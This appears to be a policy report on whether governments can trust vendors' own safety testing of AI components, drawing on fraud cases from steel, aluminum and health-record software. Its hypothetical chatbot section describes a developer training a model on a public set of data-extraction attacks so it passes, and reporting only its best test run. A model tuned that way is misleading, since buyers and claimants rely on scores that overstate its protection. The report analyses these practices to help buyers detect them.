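# Trusting vendor-reported safety testing for AI components bought by governments

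## What governments are told about the safety of the AI they buy

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, answer residents' questions, match travellers' faces and find damaged houses after a storm. Most American cities buy these systems rather than build them (Royall, 2025, *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*). Before buying, an agency wants some assurance that the product is safe, meaning that it will not leak personal records, give harmful advice, treat one group worse than another or be easily tricked. This assurance usually takes the form of test results, which are called vendor-reported when they come from the company that makes or sells the product, as they usually do.

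US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) cites a count of 621 AI contracts across the fifty states. It also describes a fraud-detection system in Michigan that wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people between 2013 and 2015, with a reported false-positive rate of 93%. The contract had no meaningful provision for independent performance audits, though at that error rate, checking twenty flagged cases by hand would have revealed the problem.

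### Why the buyer depends on the seller's tests

The buyer of a model has only a demonstration and a document, while the developer has the model itself, the training records, the logs of earlier tests and the engineers who ran them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's own statements draw on inside access but come from an interested party, while outsiders may be impartial but often cannot see enough to judge the risk. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that everyone from policymakers to ordinary users relies on the results developers publish, partly because reading a report takes no computing power.

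Agencies also have too few people who could run a test or scrutinize one. GAO interviewed officials at five federal departments and agencies, and all five reported a lack of experts such as data scientists and trouble working out how to test what they bought. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to speed up benefit decisions struggled to set criteria for choosing among the bidders.

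Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Procurement Checklists* that, without such experts, reviewers may judge a vendor's answer by whether it is plausible rather than whether it is satisfactory. Their example is software that predicts reoffending. It has the same error rate for black and white defendants, so a table of accuracy by race shows no disparity. But its errors overstate the risk for black defendants and understate it for white defendants. A buyer who does not know to ask about the direction of the errors will take the vendor's table, which is correct, as proof of fairness.

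Even an agency with qualified staff may lack the right to test. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, pressed by deadlines, used an existing contract to buy an AI tool that helps draft disaster plans. They told GAO that the contract's terms left them unable to require any testing by the vendor after the award. State contracts do not look much better. Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Transparency, a category that includes audit rights, accounted for 5.3% of the provisions, and fairness and accountability, which includes bias testing, for 2.4%. These percentages don't show how many agencies hold a usable audit right, because a long contract needs only one good clause to provide it. But an agency that signs without one may wait a long time for another chance, since the average length in a larger set of state AI contracts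 was seven years.

Developers also keep some information secret, sometimes for good reason. They have trade secrets, and a full account of how testers broke a safeguard would help the next attacker. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential. But this confidentiality means outsiders can rarely learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Other secrecy is harder to defend. Kim and Kesari report that an Idaho agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, claiming the formula was a vendor's trade secret.

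Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models, and 248 later sources, on how much detail they gave about tests for social impacts such as bias and privacy. The scale ran from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The scores don't measure whether the tests were sound. The comparison also probably favors third parties, because the researchers found the third-party papers by searching for those topics.

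Some buyers do run their own tests. The General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, runs a set of tests on leading models for a chat platform it offers to other agencies. In San Antonio, Royall led a team through nearly 30 pilots with vendors and found that image and data classifiers trained on closed campuses in distant Midwestern cities often failed on the city's own streets. A vendor's report probably would not have revealed this. But when the team tried to write requirements based on its tests into larger purchases, it found that one city lacked the market power to enforce them.

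### Tests, attestations and hidden components

The vocabulary for product assurances is older than AI. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish testing, which determines some characteristic of a product by a specified method, from attestation, a statement that the product has met a requirement. In government buying, the attestation that matters most is the supplier's own signed statement. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, reduces the idea to the question of who says that the product's performance has been demonstrated. A buyer can have a signed attestation without any testing to support it, or test results that nobody has vouched for. An attestation is also not a legal guarantee on its own, according to Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association,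 so a contract or statute has to provide one.

First-party testing is done by the supplier, second-party testing by the buyer, and third-party testing by an independent body. Most vendor-reported tests are first-party. A vendor can also pass on a report from an outside laboratory. The buyer would then want to know who chose the laboratory, who paid it and whether it produced any other reports.

The AI that needs testing is often only one component of what an agency buys. It may be a model, filter or AI feature inside a larger system, and the agency may not have asked for it. GAO found that when the General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that the agency had not required. An official told Zick and colleagues about a welfare case-management system that used AI to decide the order in which caseworkers saw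 claims. Nobody had considered AI when the purchase began, so the system never went through the special checks for AI.

### Five ways a test report can fail the buyer

Even if the agency asks for test results and gets them, the results can mislead it in five ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

The simplest form of false reporting is when a supplier skips a test the contract requires and signs that it was done. Inventing a result goes further, because someone writes down a figure that no test produced or alters one that a test did. Repeating the test will often expose an invented result, but not if the product happens to be good, because the repeat will also come out well. Raw records, such as logs and timestamps, are better evidence that a test took place.

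A supplier can run a test many times, or run many tests, and report only the favorable results. Each reported number is true and has records to support it, so the buyer needs a list of everything the supplier ran to detect the selection.

A company can tune a product to a test's questions or conditions so that it passes the test but does worse elsewhere. The reported score is still accurate, and anyone who repeats the test will get the same result. A held-out test, whose questions the company has not seen, can show the gap.

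Finally, a true test result may not apply to the version in use, because it came from a different configuration, meaning a different combination of model version, instructions, filters and connected data. This can happen without misconduct, and with AI it happens quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion accurate on the day of an assessment may mislead within days or weeks.

### The False Claims Act and the qui tam suit

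Carnahan and Phelps explain that buyers generally accept a supplier's own declaration when a faulty product would do little harm, when there are suitable penalties for selling one, or when someone can pull it from the market. Wrongly refusing someone a benefit does considerable harm, so buyers who accept a declaration about a system that could do this depend heavily on penalties. In the United States, the main one comes from the False Claims Act. Under the U.S. Code's *False claims* section, anyone who knowingly bills the federal government on a false statement owes up to three times the damage, plus penalties. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company cannot protect itself by choosing not to look. The falsehood must be material, meaning that it could influence payment. Anyone who causes a false claim is also liable, including a subcontractor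 that passes a fake result up the chain but never bills the government itself. Many cases end in settlement, which does not by itself establish what happened. The claims reported in the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* are allegations only, except where it indicates otherwise.

A private person, often an employee with inside knowledge, can bring such a case in the government's name. This is called a qui tam suit, and the person who brings it is the relator. The relator files under seal, so the defendant does not receive the complaint while the government decides whether to take over the case. If the government declines, the relator may continue alone. A successful relator typically receives 15% to 30% of the money. The Justice Department counted a record 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, but health care accounted for most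 of the money recovered that year, so the total is a poor guide to how often anyone catches a false product test. On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated a ruling that qui tam suits are unconstitutional, according to *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026), an article from the law firm Littler. The court left other constitutional challenges undecided, as lawyers point out in Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges*.

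### One safety claim, from the laboratory to the file

In a hypothetical case, a federal agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about disability benefits. It hires a prime contractor, the company that holds the contract and answers for its subcontractors. The prime contractor does not make AI models, so it licenses a general-purpose model from a developer. It also buys a filter from a third company to block dangerous inputs and outputs. Then it writes the model's instructions and connects the system to the agency's claims database. The model and the filter are both AI components.

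The agency worries most that a stranger could trick the chatbot into revealing someone else's records. According to the developer's safety report, the model resisted 196 of 200 attempts to extract personal data, or 98%. The prime contractor claims in its bid that "the proposed chatbot" resists 98% of such attempts, although the figure comes from laboratory tests of the model and the chatbot does not exist yet. The agency had asked for at least 95%. A contracting officer sees that the claimed figure is above that minimum, the prime contractor signs an attestation that the system meets the requirement, and the bid and attestation go into the file.

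Even an obvious test, such as one on the finished chatbot, may never have been run. The contract might require that test two weeks before launch, but if the database connection is late, the prime contractor might sign off without it. Or the company that supplies the filter might never have tested it in Spanish.

A contractor could make up the numbers on a safety form, or could calculate a figure and report it as a test result. Suppose a model lets 2% of extraction attempts through, and a filter company advertises that its product stops 95%. The prime contractor multiplies the model's 2% by the filter's 5% miss rate, gets 0.1%, and writes that "testing shows" 99.9% protection, though no test produced that figure. The multiplication is valid only if the filter's misses are independent of the model's, and a clever attack will probably get past both. If the filter misses exactly the attacks that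 get past the model, the real figure is still 98%.

The developer would most likely be the one choosing which test results to report. If the model really resists 96% of attempts, it would fail about eight times in a run of 200. But if the developer runs the test ten times, with small changes of wording that make no real difference, the best run will typically show about four failures, or 98% resistance. If it published only that run, the figure would come from a real test but show half the true failure rate.

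The developer may also have built the model to pass the test. If the 200 attempts come from a public collection, and the developer trained the model on them or on close copies, it may have learned to refuse those wordings and little else. It might then still help a man who asks in his own words for his former wife's new address.

By launch, the chatbot may differ from the version that was tested. The developer may have replaced the model with a newer one, and the prime contractor may have loosened the chatbot's instructions because it kept refusing ordinary questions. The 98% figure would still be true, but only for a configuration that no claimant will ever use.

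In all of these cases the agency has much the same file, with a report, a figure above 95% and a signature, but the legal position differs. The False Claims Act covers falsehoods such as signing for a test that never took place or reporting a 99.9% that no test produced, though it can be enforced only if someone discovers them. The best-of-ten figure and the model trained on its own test involve no false number, so liability would probably depend on what the companies had promised to disclose. Punishment also comes late, quite possibly after the records have leaked. An agency deciding how far to trust such a file therefore needs to know which arrangements make a false report unlikely and which only allow it to be punished afterwards.

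## Cases of skipped and falsified tests on physical goods

Governments relied on suppliers' own tests when buying steel, cable and cloth long before they bought AI. Some suppliers skipped those tests, and others misreported the results. Six American cases from military and space contracts show how this happened and how it was discovered. Two companies, Bradken and Sapa Profiles, admitted the central facts. The other four, Wellman Dynamics, Prysmian, DRI Relays and Insect Shield, settled without any finding of liability, so the government's claims about them remain allegations.

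### Bradken's submarine steel

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, casts steel parts for submarine hulls. Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding buy the castings and build the hulls for the US Navy. According to the Justice Department's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the Navy required the steel to meet set levels of strength and toughness so that it would not fail in a collision. The foundry's own laboratory reported whether the steel met these requirements. Some toughness tests had to take place at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit because steel becomes more brittle in the cold.

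The laboratory reported passing results for many castings that had failed. Over 32 years, Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy, falsified results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy, according to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). Her reputation would have reassured any buyer who looked into it. In 2014 an industry society gave her an award and called her a "world-class expert", according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy's Leading Supplier of High-Strength Submarine Steel Provided Subpar Metal* (2020).

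The fraud came out because Thomas was about to retire. *Feds*, an Associated Press report (Johnson, 2020), describes how a metallurgist training to replace her in 2017 noticed suspicious results and found test cards that someone seemed to have altered systematically. *Metallurgist Pleads Guilty to Faking Tests on U.S. Nuclear-Sub Steel* (The Maritime Executive, 2021) reports that there were also two sets of books, one with the true results and one with the passing results that went to customers. Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's managers had known before May 2017, although the company had owned the foundry since 2008. Bradken conceded that its internal controls had been too weak to catch the problem sooner.

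A supplier can report a problem promptly and still mislead the buyer about its cause and extent. Bradken fired Thomas and told the Navy about the discrepancies, but suggested they came from human error rather than fraud. It later admitted that its early statements had "minimized the evidence" of deliberate fraud and played down how widespread it might be. It also admitted that this had hindered the Navy's investigation and its efforts to deal with the risk to its submarines. Federal investigators determined the extent of the falsification by comparing the company's internal records with the results Thomas had certified. When an agent showed her falsified results going back to 1990, she conceded, "Yeah, that looks bad," and said she may have changed them because testing at such a low temperature was "a stupid requirement".

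Bradken paid $10,896,924 in June 2020 to settle the civil claims. It also signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a criminal charge and drop it after a set period if the company meets agreed conditions. Bradken's conditions included new posts to oversee the laboratory, a records system with protections against fraud, and an account of its mistakes in a trade magazine. Thomas pleaded guilty to major fraud in November 2021, and a judge sentenced her the next February to 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. By then the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, more than Bradken paid in the settlement, to assess the parts and the risk to 30 submarines. That work included 50,000 hours of engineering.

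It is less clear how dangerous the steel was. Prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed. Associated Press' *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs* reports that Thomas's lawyer told the court that the government's testing did not suggest damage to any submarine's structural integrity, and that Thomas had not acted out of greed. The judge called it a crime of pride, because Thomas thought she knew better than the people who set the standards. A fine on the company probably does little to deter someone with that motive. An engineer who thinks a required AI safety test is pointless may also be tempted to fake the results, whatever the employer stands to lose.

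### Tests that allegedly never took place

Wellman Dynamics, a foundry in Iowa, supplied large castings to the makers of Apache and Black Hawk helicopters and other military aircraft. Its contracts required tests that included pulling metal samples apart, examining the metal's fine structure and exposing it to salt fog. Prosecutors alleged that between 2014 and 2021 Wellman failed to run these tests but certified results for them anyway, according to the Justice Department's *Aircraft Parts Foundry Agrees to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. An employee, Bradley Keller, filed a qui tam suit on the government's behalf in October 2020. Whistleblowers Blog's *Aircraft Parts Manufacturer To Pay $500,000 to Settle FCA Allegations* reports that Keller also accused the company of retaliation and settled that claim for $15,000. Wellman paid the government $500,000 in 2022. The government based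 that amount on what the company could afford, so it does not indicate how serious the alleged conduct was.

The Prysmian case concerned cable for military vehicles, made at a plant in Paragould, Arkansas. The military required a series of tests on the cable, but from about 2005 to 2021 the plant allegedly skipped several of them and sent the government invented results and false certificates. Prysmian bought the plant in 2018, and the practice allegedly continued for about three years afterward.

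Prysmian later disclosed all this to the government, but a government employee noticed the problem first. According to the Justice Department's *Prysmian Cables Settles Allegations of Falsified Test Results*, an employee of the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, saw in early 2021 that the manufacturing and testing dates in the company's data were inconsistent. Prysmian investigated only after the employee refused to accept the data. The company fired four people, including the quality manager and the quality engineer, bought back the suspect cable it had shipped to its distributor, and paid $920,000 in 2024 to settle the allegations.

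DRI Relays came closer to a true self-disclosure. DRI makes electrical relays and sockets, which it could sell as military grade only if they had undergone specified tests. The government alleged that between 2015 and 2021 DRI billed for military-grade parts knowing that they had not met the testing requirements. TE Connectivity bought DRI in October 2020 and reported the missing tests to the Department of Defense in January 2021, according to the Justice Department's *DRI Relays Inc. to Pay $15.7M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. DRI settled for $15.7 million in April 2025.

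*New False Claims Act Settlement Highlights Importance Of Voluntary Self-Disclosures* (Arnholt, 2025), a lawyer's commentary on the case, reports that TE Connectivity found the gaps while merging DRI into its own business. TE described its report as voluntary, but Arnholt points out that it may have been required, since the rules for many larger federal contracts oblige a contractor to report credible evidence that it has violated the False Claims Act. The two disclosures are therefore weak evidence of how often companies would come forward without such a duty, or without a government employee already asking questions.

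DRI paid seventeen times as much as Prysmian, although its alleged misconduct lasted a much shorter time. The difference is hard to interpret because the Justice Department gave no contract value in either case and Prysmian's buy-back probably reduced the damage.

A supplier can also violate testing requirements by running the tests late. Amphenol, which makes connectors for tanks, jets and missiles, had to repeat certain tests periodically to stay on the military's list of approved suppliers. According to the Justice Department's *Amphenol Corporation Pays $18 Million To Resolve Allegations*, the company admitted that between 2012 and 2017 it did not finish this testing on time and did not immediately report some test failures. A buyer relying on Amphenol's earlier approval would not have known that the evidence behind it was out of date. A government buying an AI model faces a similar problem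 when the test report covers a version the vendor has since replaced.

### Insect Shield and the repeated test

Insect Shield treated US Army uniforms with permethrin, an insect repellent. The contracts set limits on how much permethrin the cloth should hold. Several uniform makers hired the company both to apply the chemical and to test whether it had applied the right amount, according to the Justice Department. The government could accept the uniforms only after this testing, so a failed test delayed payment. Army Times' *Insect Shield to pay $1.4M to settle Army uniform testing lawsuit* (2026) reported that the government's complaint described pressure to hurry the tests.

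In this case the laboratory did run tests. The government alleged that from 2015 to 2021 Insect Shield combined results from different rounds, relabeled samples to hide where they came from, retested uniforms more often than the contract allowed and concealed failing results. Retesting exploits chance, like the chatbot developer's best run of ten. If a bad batch has a 30% chance of passing any single test, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five. Combining rounds can have a similar effect, because a good round can bring the average back within the limits. A contractual cap on retests works only if the buyer can find out how many were run.

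Emelia Downs, a former employee, filed a qui tam suit in October 2019, and the government joined it four years later. Auditors from the Defense Contract Audit Agency then helped build the case by comparing the laboratory's data with the contract's requirements.

The company and the estate of its co-founder agreed in early 2026 to pay $1.4 million, of which Downs received $315,000, according to the Justice Department's *Insect Shield LLC and Co-Founder's Estate Agree to Pay $1.4M*. Insect Shield denies the allegations. Half of the money counts as restitution under the Justice Department's *Pro Tanto Settlement Agreement* with the company, so the total is twice the restitution, which is less than the maximum under the False Claims Act. Insect Shield may pay most of its share over two years. If it goes bankrupt before then, the government can claim $2.84 million, minus what it has already received.

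### Sapa's aluminum and two lost satellites

Sapa Profiles, an Oregon company later renamed Hydro Extrusion Portland, shaped aluminum by pushing it through dies. Some of its products went into frangible joints, which hold parts of a rocket or missile together until an explosive charge breaks them apart. The contracts required certificates that the aluminum met industry specifications for strength and stretch. A laboratory checks this by slowly pulling a sample until it breaks and recording the force at each stage.

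The company's parent admitted in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019) that employees had falsified test results. From 1996 to 2006, the manager of one plant and his colleagues changed failing figures by hand, turning a 1 into a 7 or whiting out a number and writing in a better one. From about 2002, Dennis Balius, who became supervisor of the main plant's testing laboratory, led a second scheme to alter results in the company's computers. He wrote instructions meant for correcting typing errors, which the laboratory used to teach new technicians how to change a fail to a pass. Together, the two schemes altered more than 6,000 results.

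In May 2002 an outside laboratory tested four samples of aluminum meant for frangible joints, and all four failed. Sapa's staff changed a 5 to an 8 on one form, whited out another result and shipped the metal with false certificates. Some of it ended up with the Missile Defense Agency. The laboratory had apparently tested the samples properly, but it sent its report to the seller, who could alter the results before the customer saw them. An AI buyer who wants a third-party test should therefore get the report directly from the tester.

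Neither audits nor employees' objections stopped the faking. Balius had technicians run the pulling machine faster than the standard allowed, to get through more tests, and told them to slow it down before customer visits and laboratory audits. One employee told Balius, and later the quality-assurance manager, about the handwritten changes. The manager replied that new software would soon make them impossible. In July 2014 a technician wrote to the main plant's manager that faking tests was "a daily practice". The plant manager asked the same quality-assurance manager to speak to the technician, and the faking continued.

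By then NASA's inspector general was investigating. Sapa had answered the inspector general's April 2013 subpoena with black-and-white scans that did not clearly show the changes. In 2014 investigators asked for the original forms, and Sapa's outside lawyers noticed the different inks while preparing them. The lawyers then interviewed Balius, who did not mention the computer scheme, which continued until the summer of 2015.

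Sapa and its parent agreed to pay $46 million to NASA, the Department of Defense and other customers, according to the Justice Department's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*. Sapa had sold the falsely certified aluminum for about $8.9 million, at a profit of about $1.8 million, so the payment was about five times the sales and 25 times the profit. Balius was sentenced to three years in prison.

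Two NASA science satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011, failed to reach orbit because the shell around each one did not separate from the rocket. NASA's investigators concluded that Sapa's faulty aluminum was the cause. The agency puts the loss at more than $700 million, about fifteen times Sapa's payment, only part of which went to NASA.

Sapa disputes that its aluminum caused the failures, and its admissions don't cover them. An earlier NASA board investigated the Glory launch but found no root cause, partly because it had no debris to examine. According to NASA's *Overview of the Glory Mishap Investigation Results for Public Release*, the board found that one side of the joint had not fully broken. It suspected that a rubber part inside had slumped during launch, and it criticized the lack of testing on the joint as a whole. NASA's launch specialists blamed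 the metal only after years of further work. They may well be right, but no court has ruled on the cause.

The other losses are less contentious. The Missile Defense Agency put the cost of replacing its parts at about $15.3 million, and NASA estimated its investigative and other costs at about $9 million. The $46 million is almost twice the sum of these, so whether the penalty was adequate depends largely on whether one counts the satellites. Either way, the total value of the aluminum was a poor guide to the harm it could do, and the same could be true of an AI filter that costs very little compared with the system around it.

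### Who found out, and when

The table compares the six cases. The fourth column gives the approximate time between the start of the conduct and the government's first evidence of it.

| Company | Conduct | Period | Years until discovery | First source of discovery | Paid | Status of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradken | Changed failing steel results | 1985–2017 | 32 | Lab director's successor | $10.9 million | Admitted |
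| Sapa/Hydro | Changed failing aluminum results | 1996–2015 | 18 | NASA investigation | $46 million | Admitted, except the cause of the launch failures |
| Prysmian | Skipped cable tests and invented results | About 2005–2021 | 16 | Government employee checking data | $920,000 | Alleged |
| Wellman Dynamics | Certified tests it had not run | 2014–2021 | 6 | Employee | $500,000 | Alleged |
| DRI Relays | Sold parts without required tests | 2015–2021 | 6 | New owner | $15.7 million | Alleged |
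| Insect Shield | Mixed, relabeled and repeated tests | 2015–2021 | 5 | Former employee | $1.4 million | Alleged and denied |

The shorter periods in the table may understate how long the frauds lasted. Bradken's fraud began in 1985, but its settlement agreement with the Justice Department covered civil claims only from August 2009 to May 2017, probably because the law limits how far back the government can sue. The other settlements may also leave out earlier years, so the table doesn't show that newer frauds come to light faster.

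In four of the six cases, someone inside the company or, at DRI, its new owner discovered the problem. Being new seems to have helped. A newcomer uncovered Bradken's fraud, and TE Connectivity noticed the missing tests within about three months of buying DRI. But a change of ownership is not a reliable check, since Bradken owned its foundry for nine years and Prysmian its plant for about three before anyone reported a problem.

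Prysmian's was the only case in which a routine government check caught the problem. The employee found it by comparing two sets of dates, which required the test data but no laboratory. NASA's discovery came out of the investigation into the lost satellites. Jim Norman, NASA's director for launch services, explained that the agency does some testing of its own but cannot retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify them.

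The supplier's own records often contained the evidence. Bradken had altered cards, Sapa had forms in two colors of ink, and government auditors could compare Insect Shield's laboratory data with its contracts. A buyer with the right to see original records, and staff who used it, might have found some of these problems years earlier. Copies are not always enough, as with Sapa's scans, and records can also disappear. NASA tested aluminum from a 2007 shipment that Sapa had certified as passing, and it failed, but nobody could recover the original test data, so it is unknown whether Sapa's staff had altered the result. NASA still had the metal to test, but the buyer of an AI service may be unable to retest the model if the developer has withdrawn the version it tested. A contract may therefore need to require the developer to keep both that version and the logs.

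Prime contractors don't seem to have done much to catch the skipped and falsified tests. Bradken, Sapa, Wellman and Insect Shield all sold to other companies, which then billed the government or another contractor, and the Justice Department did not credit a prime contractor with the discovery in any of these cases. A prime contractor that relies on a component maker's certificate signs off on the component without testing it.

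The practice did not always stop once someone discovered it. Sapa's computer scheme continued for more than two years after the subpoena, and the conduct alleged against Insect Shield continued for two years after Downs sued. An agency may keep accepting goods on the basis of doubtful tests while a qui tam suit is under seal.

### The limits of case reports

These cases don't show whether military suppliers falsify tests often or rarely, because they include only the frauds that someone detected. Bradken's fraud might still be undetected if Thomas had trained a successor who shared her view of the cold test.

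To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many suppliers report tests and what share of the dishonest ones get caught. Suppose that these six were the only known offenders among 6,000 suppliers. The rate would be 0.1% if the government catches every offender, but 5%, or 300 suppliers, if it catches one in fifty. The case files give no basis for choosing between these figures. There are also more than six known offenders, as Amphenol's case shows. ITT Cannon, another maker of connectors, paid $11 million over allegations that it had sold the military connectors without proper testing, according to the Justice Department's *ITT Cannon to Pay $11 Million to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

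The cases also make routine inspection look worse than it probably is. When an inspector rejects a bad batch, the supplier usually replaces it and no lawsuit follows. Lawsuits tend to come from the times when inspection failed or nobody inspected. Only one of the six discoveries came from a routine check, but this does not mean that such checks catch one false report in six. We also cannot tell how many suppliers stayed honest because they expected an inspector.

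Settlements also leave much of the government's account untested at trial. A company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial even if it has a good defense, and the government may accept less than it is owed because its evidence is weak or the company is short of money. The public account comes mostly from prosecutors, who have little reason to discuss what the buyer could have noticed. A skipped test doesn't show that the product was bad. The parts from Wellman and DRI may have been sound, but their buyers could not know without the tests.

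To estimate the rate of false reporting, which these cases can't establish, someone would have to pick reports at random, including those nobody suspects, and repeat the tests.

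## Cases of software suppliers who gamed certification or overstated their own scores

Repeating a test does not expose a supplier who built the product to pass it. This is easy to do with software, which can work one way during testing and another way for the customer. Three makers of health-record software allegedly got past independent testers this way. For several years, defense contractors graded their own cybersecurity and filed the scores without an independent test.

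The defense contractor MORSECORP admitted the central facts, and the carmaker Volkswagen pleaded guilty. The other suppliers in these cases settled, and the government's claims about them remain allegations.

### eClinicalWorks and the 16 drugs

In 2011 the US government began paying doctors to replace paper records with electronic ones. A doctor could receive up to $43,720 from Medicare or $63,750 from Medicaid over several years, but only for using certified software, so doctors had little reason to buy uncertified products. To get certified, a vendor attested to a certification body that its product met the federal criteria, and then an accredited laboratory tested the product. The laboratory followed a step-by-step script that vendors could read in advance.

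One criterion required software to write electronic prescriptions using RxNorm, a standard vocabulary with a separate code for each drug, formulation and dose, so that doctors' and pharmacies' systems would identify drugs the same way. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* alleges that staff at eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, saw that the test script called for 16 drugs and typed those 16 codes into the version for testing instead of connecting the software to the full database. The software produced the correct code for all 16 prescriptions the laboratory requested, and the certification body approved it in July 2013.

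Real prescriptions went out with other identifiers, some of which were wrong. A business partner warned eClinicalWorks in 2014 and 2015 that the drug descriptions on some prescriptions did not match the codes. In March 2016 the company told its customers that such a mismatch could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the case. He had helped many medical practices set up the software, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that wrote about the settlement, so he saw how it behaved after testing. His qui tam suit, filed on May 1, 2015, alleged that bugs and other problems made the software ineligible for the payments. That same month, the certification body retested the prescription function using the same script with the same 16 drugs, and eClinicalWorks passed again.

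The company and three of its founders agreed in 2017 to pay almost all of a $155 million settlement. A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Delaney received about $30 million, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*. The settlement also covered other alleged defects and payments to customers who recommended the product, so the $155 million was not for the 16 codes alone.

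Ropes & Gray thought the government's complaint arguably read like "hyper-technical critiques of an extraordinarily complex software program", which is a fair description of some of it. Several of the alleged defects appeared only in particular situations, such as when a doctor had not linked an imaging order to a diagnosis, and all large programs have bugs. But typing in exactly the 16 codes on a test script has to be deliberate.

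### Why an independent test missed it

The laboratory was accredited and independent, it apparently ran the test exactly as written, and nobody accused it of dishonesty. But 16 correct answers are good evidence about all the other drugs only if the vendor cannot treat the 16 differently. Because the vendor knew which drugs would come up, the result showed only that the software could handle those drugs. The retest in 2015 added no information, because a product built for the test script will pass it every time.

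A small change to the test would probably have caught the problem. If the tester had also picked one drug at random from a list of 1,000 common ones, there was a more than 98% chance that it would have fallen outside the 16 and the software would have failed. Held-out tests rely on the same idea. Publishing the script let honest vendors see what the criteria meant in practice, but the government could have published the method and kept the drugs secret.

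In spring 2015 the certification body did catch another problem, ruling that eClinicalWorks' software failed a requirement to let a practice export all its patients' records at once. A customer had been pressing the company about this for months. A missing function is much harder to hide from customers than a wrong code inside a message to a pharmacy.

Legally, the vendor's attestation was supposed to cover what the test left out. A federal judge in the Middle District of Georgia explained in *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC* that vendors vouch for their software's compliance with every requirement "whether or not it is tested". This makes a gamed test easier to punish, but it does not help a buyer check whether the attestation is true. The next edition of the certification criteria moved some requirements to attestation alone.

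### Five years under supervision

As part of the settlement, eClinicalWorks signed a five-year *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2017), which placed it under the supervision of the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General. It required the company to appoint a compliance officer who did not answer to its lawyers or its finance chief. Senior executives had to certify every year that, to the best of their knowledge, their departments followed the rules. Customers got a current list of known safety problems, free updates, and the right to move their data to a competitor without penalty.

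The agreement also required the company to hire an outside firm to examine how it built and tested its software and to report to the inspector general twice a year. The firm was Quandary Peak Research. The account that follows comes mainly from the Georgia court's 2025 ruling in a second qui tam suit, which three computer specialists brought in 2018 over security flaws in a later version of the software. The judge was deciding whether the case should go to trial and had to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favor, so much of the account rests on evidence that no jury weighed.

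The overseer learned far more than the certification laboratory had. In December 2017 it reported that the job of the company's certification team seemed to be passing the test "and little else". The overseer could not confirm that the software met the requirements in real use. By July 2020 it considered the software unsafe and did not expect that to change before the agreement expired.

The overseer also found that it could not rely on what the company reported. Security managers had said that a known problem persisted at 1.6% of customers, but the overseer later put the figure at about 93%. After anonymous tips about falsified records, it made a random spot check and found that security staff had handed over falsified reports for three months of 2020. Until that check, the overseer had relied partly on the company's own reports, even though it was supervising the company closely.

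The inspector general had limited success collecting penalties from eClinicalWorks. The company paid $132,500 in 2018 for reporting safety risks late. When the inspector general demanded another $2.7 million in 2019, the company negotiated extra obligations instead of paying.

eClinicalWorks then accused some members of the overseer's team of ethnic bias and asked the inspector general to dismiss the firm. The firm denied the accusation, and the inspector general refused. The company pursued the claim against the firm directly, and the two reached a confidential settlement that replaced key members of the team, including its leader. The firm also had to certify that it had not told the government about the settlement, and promise not to unless asked. The new leader testified to having no training in software security. According to the plaintiffs, the later reports were much milder. Readers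 could not tell from those reports whether the software had improved or the new team was less demanding.

The second suit settled mid-trial in late July 2026, on confidential terms. eClinicalWorks denied the allegations, and there was no verdict on whether its certification was false. The company's lawyers had hired consultants to test the plaintiffs' claims, and the tests confirmed some of them. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Order* (2026) describes a "widespread, long-running cover-up" of the links between those consultants and the company's expert witness, whose report had drawn on their work. The judge found that eClinicalWorks had acted in bad faith, and two law firms agreed to pay $2 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Law firms fined $2M over widespread, long-running cover-up in Georgia case* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer said they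 had spent two years fighting for information that was due to them from the start. If a court that can impose sanctions needs that long to get a supplier's unfavorable tests, a contracting officer who asks for them may never see them.

### Greenway, NextGen and Volkswagen

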